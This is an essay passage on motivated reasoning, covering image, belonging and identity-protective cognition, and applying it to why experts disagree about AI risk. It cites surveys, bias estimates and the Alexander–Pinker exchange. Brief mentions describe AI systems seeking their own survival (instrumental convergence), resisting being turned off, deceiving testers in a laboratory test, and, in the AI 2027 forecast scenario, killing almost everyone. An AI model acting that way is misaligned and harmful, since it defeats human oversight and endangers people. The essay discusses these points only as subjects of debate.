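Image and belonging both depend on what other people think, but they reward different behaviour. People who want a good image try to impress others, who may be strangers, while people who want to belong need only keep their place among those they already know, usually by not standing out. A contrarian opinion can improve someone's image with strangers but endanger their place in their own group. In some cultures, people resent anyone who seems to think too highly of themselves, and members may keep their self-esteem low to fit in.

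Outsiders can seldom confirm that someone holds a belief for the sake of image. A man who says that machine learning will change the world may have studied the evidence, may have absorbed the view because it is fashionable, or may not believe it at all. The Motte's reviewer has seen people dismiss seemingly sincere opinions as virtue signalling, and prefers to take people at their word unless there is a reason not to. One of Galef's own examples shows how easy it is to confuse self-deception with pretence. A student called Dana won approval by pretending that she couldn't even understand jealousy. If she knew she was pretending, she deceived other people but not herself.

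Private payments for accuracy can help to distinguish what people believe from what they only claim to believe, since they give people a reason to answer sincerely. Schwardmann and colleagues cite a study by John Bullock and colleagues (2015) in which such payments reduced the gap between partisans' answers to factual questions, which suggests that some of the gap came from answers they didn't believe. The gap between the debaters' answers on the facts did not shrink when the prize rose, so they probably believed what they said. But payments can't show why someone holds a sincere belief. Of the six functions, image has some of the weakest direct evidence.

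A person can also make a good impression honestly by choosing a different audience. Since nobody can please everyone, Galef suggests trying to please the kind of people one would most like to have around, and taking pride in being someone who admits mistakes. This works only if the people whose opinion matters admire those who admit mistakes.

### Belonging

A group can punish doubt severely. In some religious communities, a member who stops believing may lose their family and livelihood. Galef describes Katja, who grew up in what she called a "hippie" town and felt sick when she came across a good economic argument for logging companies.

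Agreeing with one's group isn't always motivated reasoning, because the group may know something the person doesn't. If all of a person's friends jump off a bridge, a fire on the bridge is a more likely explanation than all of them losing their judgment at once. Galef's test is whether the person would want to know if the group were wrong.

Galef cites two studies of people facing unwelcome evidence about their group. In one, people who identified strongly as gamers were more sceptical of research showing that video games do harm. In the other, people who felt strong solidarity with the Catholic Church were more sceptical of accusations of sexual abuse against priests. Both results fit the belonging function, but personal experience could also explain them. Gamers may know many peaceful gamers, and committed Catholics may have known many priests they had reason to trust.

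Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, uses the term "identity-protective cognition" for the tendency to judge evidence by whether it suits one's group. One person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but that person can lose friends by holding an opinion their group rejects. Galef describes a survey by Kahan in which, among people with the least scientific knowledge and reasoning ability, about a third of both liberals and conservatives believed that humans were causing global warming. Among those with the most, nearly all liberals believed it, but only 20 percent of conservatives did.

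Kahan and colleagues tested whether skill makes the bias worse by giving people a table of results from a trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Many people see the 223 and conclude that the cream works, but the proportions show the opposite:

223 / (223 + 75) = 75 percent, against 107 / (107 + 21) = 84 percent.

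Other participants saw the same kind of numbers presented as evidence about gun control and crime. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun control problem, their skill helped mostly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate people were also the most divided. Kahan called this "motivated numeracy".

Emil Persson and colleagues failed to reproduce the result in a preregistered replication in 2021, and in 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American sample. These studies are evidence against the claim that numerical skill makes partisan bias worse, but they don't settle whether partisans are biased at all. The pattern in the climate survey still needs an explanation, and one possibility is that well-informed liberals and conservatives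 have spent years learning from different sources.

### Telling a motive from a prior belief

That possibility points to the strongest general objection to research on motivated reasoning, which critics were already making in the 1970s. They argued that prior beliefs can explain the results without any motive. For example, someone with good reason to think a drug is safe should suspect a mistake in the one study that finds it dangerous.

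Andrew Little (2025), in *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating*, argues that the problem goes deeper. A simple version of the argument uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief. It multiplies a person's prior odds, meaning the odds she gave a claim before seeing the evidence, by the strength of the evidence:

new odds = prior odds × strength of evidence

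Now suppose that wishful thinking multiplies the result by some number *m*, which is greater than 1 for a claim that she wants to be true:

new odds = *m* × prior odds × strength of evidence

A person with no wishes, but with prior odds *m* times as high, would reach the same answer whatever the evidence. If a wishful person starts at even odds, has an *m* of 3, and sees evidence that should halve the odds, she ends up at 3 to 2 in favour. So does an unbiased person who started at 3 to 1. Asking people for their prior beliefs doesn't solve the problem, because a wish may already have shaped the beliefs they report.

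Experiments can avoid this problem by changing only what people want. Engelmann's did this with electric shocks, and the debating study did it by assigning sides at random. But the debaters also looked for different arguments depending on their side, and this may have changed their beliefs even if what they wanted to believe had no effect.

Erica Dawson, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (2002) used a logic puzzle, the Wason selection task. People see four cards and must decide which to turn over to test a rule, such as "people with this trait die young". They need to check someone who has the trait, and someone who lived long, to see whether that person had it. Most people forget the second check. Participants did far better when the rule implied that they themselves would die early. Prior beliefs can't change which cards are correct, so this is good evidence that people look harder for flaws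 in conclusions they dislike. It isn't conclusive, because healthy people may find such a rule implausible, which is itself a reason to look for exceptions.

In *Of Preferences and Priors*, Jared Celniker and Peter Ditto (2024) tried to separate what partisans wanted to be true from what they expected to be true when they evaluated scientific evidence. They concluded that preferences biased people's evaluations beyond what prior beliefs could explain. The study bears more directly on politics than a card puzzle does, but its conclusion depends on how well questionnaires can measure preferences and prior beliefs separately.

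Together these experiments are strong evidence that motives can bias reasoning. The evidence for belonging is weaker, because experimenters can assign people a side in a debate but not a Catholic upbringing. The gamer and Catholic studies instead compared committed members with lukewarm ones, and any differences between them could come from either loyalty or experience.

### Choosing a group, and staying in one

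Galef suggests that people can belong without self-deception by finding a community where it is safe to be honest. She says that among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, she can disagree with the consensus without losing standing, as long as she makes a good-faith effort to get things right. People who can't move can look for such a community online.

A community chosen for its productive arguments may not keep having them. Galef praises an internet forum where feminists and their critics argued productively under strict rules, but The Motte's reviewer, who spent a lot of time there, has been less impressed by it in recent years. A group that prides itself on truth-seeking may also develop opinions that members hesitate to question.

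For people who stay where they are, Galef recommends holding an identity lightly, treating "feminist" or "conservative" as a description rather than a source of pride. One exercise is Caplan's ideological Turing test, in which a person tries to explain an opposing view well enough that its supporters would take her for one of them. Galef argues that this also makes people more persuasive, since it is hard to change the minds of people you only caricature. An activist can still hold strong views and join disruptive protests, but should ask whether a protest will change anything or only make the protesters feel good.

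Holding an identity lightly makes it easier to notice doubts, but the group may still punish anyone who voices them. A teenager who depends on devout parents, or a worker in a one-industry town, can't easily find new friends. They can believe what the evidence supports and keep quiet about it. This avoids self-deception but means deceiving others, sometimes for years, with the mental effort and risk of exposure that von Hippel and Trivers think self-deception evolved to avoid. The economist Timur Kuran argues that when everyone hides their dissent, people become less aware of the alternatives, so each doubter who keeps quiet makes it harder for others to speak.

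## The six functions in beliefs about AI risk and AI optimism

Some AI experts believe advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Others, who know the technology just as well, believe this danger is negligible and that AI will make life far better.

Writers on both sides have suggested that wishes help explain the disagreement. Andy Masley (2026) describes what draws him to optimism in *Thinking about the future of AI shouldn’t feel like choosing options...*, an essay. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit (2025) asks why people might come to welcome the replacement of humanity by AI. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist known for his online courses, lists incentives for alarm in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in his newsletter The Batch (30 October 2024). Seth Herd, who studied the brain basis of bias before turning to AI safety, finds motives for both optimism and alarm in *Motivated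 reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (2026).

Each of Galef's functions could support either belief. Where a cell names no writer, it is only an illustration.

| Function | Belief that the risk is low | Belief that the risk is high |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | Masley: everyday life feels too solid for catastrophe | Illustration: a person who is sure of doom can stop trying |
| Self-esteem | Kulveit: people who build AI can see themselves as heroes | Herd: worriers can see themselves as farsighted |
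| Morale | Illustration: an engineer works happily on something she expects to go well | Illustration: a researcher works harder if the world is at stake |
| Persuasion | Illustration: a founder who believes his product is safe sells it better | Ng: alarm helps win over investors and lawmakers |
| Image | Masley: optimism suits an upbeat, cool-headed person | Ng: people who warn of disaster get attention and can play saviour |
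| Belonging | Kulveit: people want to be on the winning side of history | Illustration: a doubter might lose friends who work on AI safety |

### What draws people to each view

Masley likes markets, is grateful for technology, and admits to being "very strongly motivated by the type of guy I’d be" if he held a given belief. He is most attracted to the view that AI will leave humanity safe and make the world wonderfully strange, because he feels ready for such a world. This combines image and self-esteem, since he wants to impress both other people and himself. He also describes the comfort of walking past his local bookshop and café, which feel so real that AI risk seems like a language game. He thinks the same impulses would have led him to play down the world wars before they began.

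He has resisted them at least once. Before COVID-19 closed the school where he taught, he told his students to take their things home every day, while most other teachers were still laughing off the idea. He got there by following the spread of the virus until he could no longer project it forward without schools closing, not by examining his motives. The same attention to numbers has reassured him at other times. When somebody sent an anonymous shooting threat, he went to work anyway because such threats are so often false.

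Kulveit examines a rarer belief, successionism, which presents the replacement of humanity by AI as desirable, heroic or inevitable. Successionists may agree that AI will end humanity and deny only that this is bad. Kulveit argues that thinking about AI is painful in several ways, and that people are drawn to ideas that relieve the pain. Most people who build AI know the arguments that it is dangerous, but they want to see themselves as heroes. It is sad to imagine becoming obsolete and dreadful to imagine extinction. People have also learned from the last few centuries that progress is good. Many relieve the tension by deciding that the risk is low, or that it is better for "the good guys" to build AI first. Successionism goes further and presents extinction as a kind of inheritance. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, calls future machines our "mind children".

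The incentives Ng describes push the other way. A company that warns about AI gets publicity, makes its product look powerful enough to invest in, and encourages governments to put burdens on its competitors. Most of these are reasons to say that AI is dangerous, not to believe it, but Ng also describes how saying it can lead people to believe it. He has seen people give mild warnings, receive attention and praise, and become more alarmist. Some of them then stay alarmist because they want to be consistent with what they have said.

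Herd adds that small biases compound, because forming a view about AI takes many steps. A person frames the question, selects evidence, evaluates it, and remembers some of it better than the rest. The people she trusts have done the same before passing on their conclusions. Herd treats the bias at each step as a number that multiplies the odds of the conclusion she favours. For a scientist who looks at all the evidence but is attached to her own framing, he uses 1.25 for framing, 1.1 for selection, 1.12 for evaluation and 1.1 for memory. He then counts all four again for the influence of other people:

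(1.25 × 1.1 × 1.12 × 1.1)² ≈ 2.87

He lowers the result to 2.3 because the biases don't all push in the same direction. If an unbiased reading of the evidence would leave her at 50 percent, she ends up at about 69 percent. A colleague with the opposite wishes ends up at about 31 percent. Herd's figure is 58 percent for someone who works very hard against bias, 86 percent for a typical person, and 97 percent for a strongly motivated person in an echo chamber.

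Herd stresses that these are rough estimates. He bases the number for evaluation on experiments in which people typically rated evidence 8 to 16 percent higher when they liked it, but a rating that is 12 percent higher may not raise a person's odds by 12 percent. The numbers for framing and most of the social effects are guesses. Still, the calculation makes it plausible that two careful people could reach very different beliefs without either making a large mistake at any one step.

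### A motive does not refute a belief

None of this shows who is right. A company that sells smoke alarms gains when people fear fires, but the danger of fire is real. Masley would like AI to be safe, and it may be. *Most of my concerns about AI are probably irrelevant* (2026) describes a programmer's worries about the safety and correctness of software written with AI. The programmer admits that he may be reasoning towards conclusions that benefit him, but adds that he could be wrong about many of his concerns and still right about one or two.

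A motive does make a person's opinion weaker evidence. Suppose that a seller of smoke alarms would call a house dangerous 90 percent of the time, whether or not it was. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = prior odds × 0.9 / 0.9 = prior odds.

His warning is not evidence either way about whether the house is safe, so the householder should ignore it and inspect the wiring. Similarly, a reader convinced by Ng's account of the incentives should give less weight to an AI company's warnings, and then judge the arguments as if nobody stood to gain from them.

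If people have motives to believe that AI risk is high and motives to believe that it is low, a motive on one side doesn't show which side is right. To use motives as evidence against one side, someone would have to show that they have distorted judgement more on that side than on the other, and none of these four writers has measured that.

A reader of Kulveit's post objected that Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, so he naturally prefers an explanation in which people did not reason their way to it. Applied generally, this kind of explanation would discredit almost any belief, including belief in AI risk. The economist Tyler Cowen, for instance, has suggested that part of the appeal of AI risk is the feeling of having a secret, high-stakes insight.

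Kulveit answered that he doesn't explain most beliefs this way. Many ideas spread because they are useful, such as the rule of stopping at red lights. Successionism doesn't help people predict anything or cooperate, he argued, and questions of ultimate value are so hard that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any answer. He added that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he has in mind, and that competent people who examine the arguments see clear mistakes. He also agreed that the spread of belief in AI risk is itself a somewhat strange case. His answer is reasonable, but it changes the argument. If the case for successionism contains clear mistakes, those mistakes count against it, and dread only helps explain why people overlook them.

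Ng would probably agree. He says in his letter that the motives behind a particular person's actions are hard to guess, that he strongly supports open-source AI, and that arguments of substance "ultimately carry the most weight". But he makes few such arguments in the letter, because he assumes that fears of extinction are closer to science fiction than to science, and asks why well-informed people have them.

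Suspicion of bias can also go too far. One commenter on Herd's post argued that people who are confident while experts disagree should be very suspicious of themselves, but not infinitely suspicious, because someone who understands the arguments on every side can occasionally see which are wrong. Herd accepts that people can be justifiably confident about narrow questions, but thinks they claim this kind of insight much more often than they have it.

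### Unfamiliar arguments and different premises

People may also disagree about AI for reasons unrelated to their wishes, perhaps because some of them have never encountered the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 AI experts and surveyed 111, most of them academics. Of those who answered, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival, because those things help with almost any goal.

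Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in their answers. The gap was wider for the claim that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Among experts who knew about scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed with the claim, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

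Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but the survey can't establish this. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Others may not know the arguments because they avoid an unpleasant subject, which would make their unfamiliarity motivated. Safety researchers know the terms best, but their careers also depend on the risk being real. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Either knowledge or self-interest could explain that order.

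Field also tried to change what the experts knew by randomly giving each of them one of four short readings. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article for comparison. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change wasn't statistically significant. This is weak evidence against unfamiliarity as the main explanation, because the readings were short and only 87 people got that far in the survey.

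Experts who know the same arguments may still set up the question differently. Herd contrasts two analyses from 2022. Joe Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, multiplied their probabilities, and got about 5 percent, which he later raised to 10. Nate Soares listed conditions that must all hold for humanity to avoid a catastrophe, and put the chance of one above 90 percent. A simple example shows how much the framing matters. If six steps each have a 60 percent chance, the chance that all six happen is

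0.6⁶ ≈ 5 percent.

The chance of catastrophe is 5 percent if these are steps to catastrophe and 95 percent if they are steps to safety. An analyst can reach either answer without wanting it, but someone who wanted a particular answer could easily choose the framing that produces it.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines which premises optimists and pessimists about AI risk disagree on. The researchers used AI models to extract arguments from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show, and compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones. Where the two sides contradicted each other, 40.1 percent of the underlying disagreements were about causes, such as whether many good AI systems could make another system's failure recoverable. Another 25.7 percent were about forecasts, such as whether AI will improve gradually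 enough for safety measures to keep up. Only 19.0 percent were about current facts and 11.1 percent about values. Even Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, although Field reports that LeCun puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero and Yampolskiy puts it at 99 percent.

Koçak and colleagues' result is compatible with motivated reasoning, since they make no claim about why people argue as they do, and what guests say on a podcast may not be what convinced them. Kunda's condition, that people can find a reasonable-looking justification, is easily met for forecasts about future technology in either direction. But honest people would also disagree about these forecasts, and evidence about how gradually AI improves can change a forecast whatever the motive behind it.

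### Do workers think their own jobs are safer?

Engelmann's method of changing only people's motives could measure motivated belief about AI directly. An experimenter could, for example, give a random half of the participants shares in an AI company before asking everyone about AI risk. A search of research from 2025 and 2026 found no such experiment, though one may exist. Surveys that ask workers about their own jobs and about other people's come closest.

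In a December 2025 survey of American workers, 10 percent were worried about losing their own job to AI, while 60 percent expected AI to bring layoffs or a smaller workforce in their industry (Bracha, Hagler and Tang, *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Boston Fed, 2026). In trade, manufacturing and transportation, the figures were 3 percent and 65 percent. Both answers can be right, so the gap need not mean that people are comforting themselves. If AI eliminates one job in ten in an industry, everyone there can correctly expect layoffs while nine in ten correctly expect to keep their jobs. The questions also differ, since one is about worry and the other about expectations.

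Other surveys show no consistent pattern. According to *What is Work For?* (2026), American and British workers rated AI as worse for society than for themselves, but workers in Denmark and especially India did the opposite. White-collar workers, whose jobs seem more exposed to AI, were more likely than manual and service workers to think it would replace them (40 percent versus 29 percent). If comfort were the main influence on their answers, we might expect the most exposed workers to play down the threat.

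In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), 97.7 percent of German tax advisers underestimated how much of their own work computers could already do, compared with a research institute's benchmark. But 99.3 percent also underestimated it for tax clerks, so a wish to protect their own jobs can't be the whole explanation. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) comes closer to identifying a motive. Participants expected people they knew well to be much less likely than Americans in general to use AI chatbots for writing messages, perhaps because they wanted to think well of their friends. But they may also have known something about their friends' habits, and the question was not about risk.

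### Testing one's own belief

People can look for such motives in themselves. In her fifth chapter, Galef compares motivated reasoning to forcing, a trick in which a magician asks a spectator to point to one of two cards. If she points to the left card, he says it is hers. If she points to the right one, he takes it away, leaving her with the left. She doesn't notice the trick because she sees only one of the two outcomes. Galef's thought experiments let people see the other outcome by imagining a change that ought to be irrelevant. In the conformity test, people ask themselves whether they would still hold a view if others gave it up. In the selective skeptic test, they ask how credible they would find a piece of evidence if it supported the other side.

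An accountant might believe that her profession will employ at least as many people in five years as it does now, and a student might believe that an AI accident or attack will kill a thousand people within five years. To apply the conformity test, the accountant imagines that all her colleagues have started retraining, and the student imagines that the friends who introduced him to AI safety have lost interest in it. If their confidence drops, they have been relying on other people, which is reasonable only if those people know something they don't.

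For the selective skeptic test, the accountant picks a study she likes, which found no job losses at firms that use AI, and asks whether she would have called it too small or too early if it had found heavy losses. The student picks a laboratory test in which an AI model deceived its testers, and asks whether he would have dismissed it as artificial if the model had behaved well. A double standard wouldn't show whether the evidence is good, but it would be a reason to look at it again.

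The equivalent bet, from Galef's sixth chapter, turns a feeling of confidence into a number. Suppose the accountant says she is 90 percent sure that her profession won't have shrunk in five years. She imagines two ways to win $1,000 at that time. She wins the first bet if her profession hasn't shrunk, and the second if she draws a white ball from a box of nine white balls and one black. If she prefers the box, she is less than 90 percent sure. She then replaces white balls with black ones until she has no preference between the two bets. If that happens at six white balls, she is about 60 percent sure. The student can do the same with his prediction.

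This method fails for extinction. A prize for correctly predicting extinction is worthless because nobody will be alive to collect it. Betting on survival doesn't help either. If humanity dies out, the bet and the box are both worth nothing. If it survives, the bet always pays and the box pays only sometimes, so everyone should prefer the bet, however worried they are. To find out how worried they are, people have to bet on events that would come before extinction.

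Imagined bets still depend on honest answers. Comparing predictions with events is a better check, because wishes can't change what happened. Scott Alexander and the psychologist Steven Pinker checked each other's predictions this way in the autumn of 2026. In October, Alexander reviewed Pinker's record in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). In 2022, AI models often couldn't say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then one more. Alexander expected larger models to manage it and Pinker doubted it, but GPT-4 could do it easily. In 2023, Pinker doubted that AI would improve exponentially. By the time of Alexander's letter, an internal OpenAI model had solved Navier-Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow.

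In November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) discussed *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote in 2025. In one of the forecast's endings, an AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030. Pinker noted that 2027, which *AI 2027* had called the most likely year, was about six weeks away. He also noted that Alexander puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three, but gives no date.

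Alexander has the stronger case so far, because the events he cites have happened. They show that Pinker underestimated how capable AI would become, but not that capable AI is dangerous. Pinker's comparison comes too early. He acknowledges that the authors' median dates were later than 2027, and a forecast spread over many years can miss its most likely year without being a bad forecast. But he is right to object that the one-in-five chance has no date, since no particular year's events could prove it wrong. Readers can avoid both problems when testing their own views of AI by writing down now what they expect to happen, by when, and what would change their minds.
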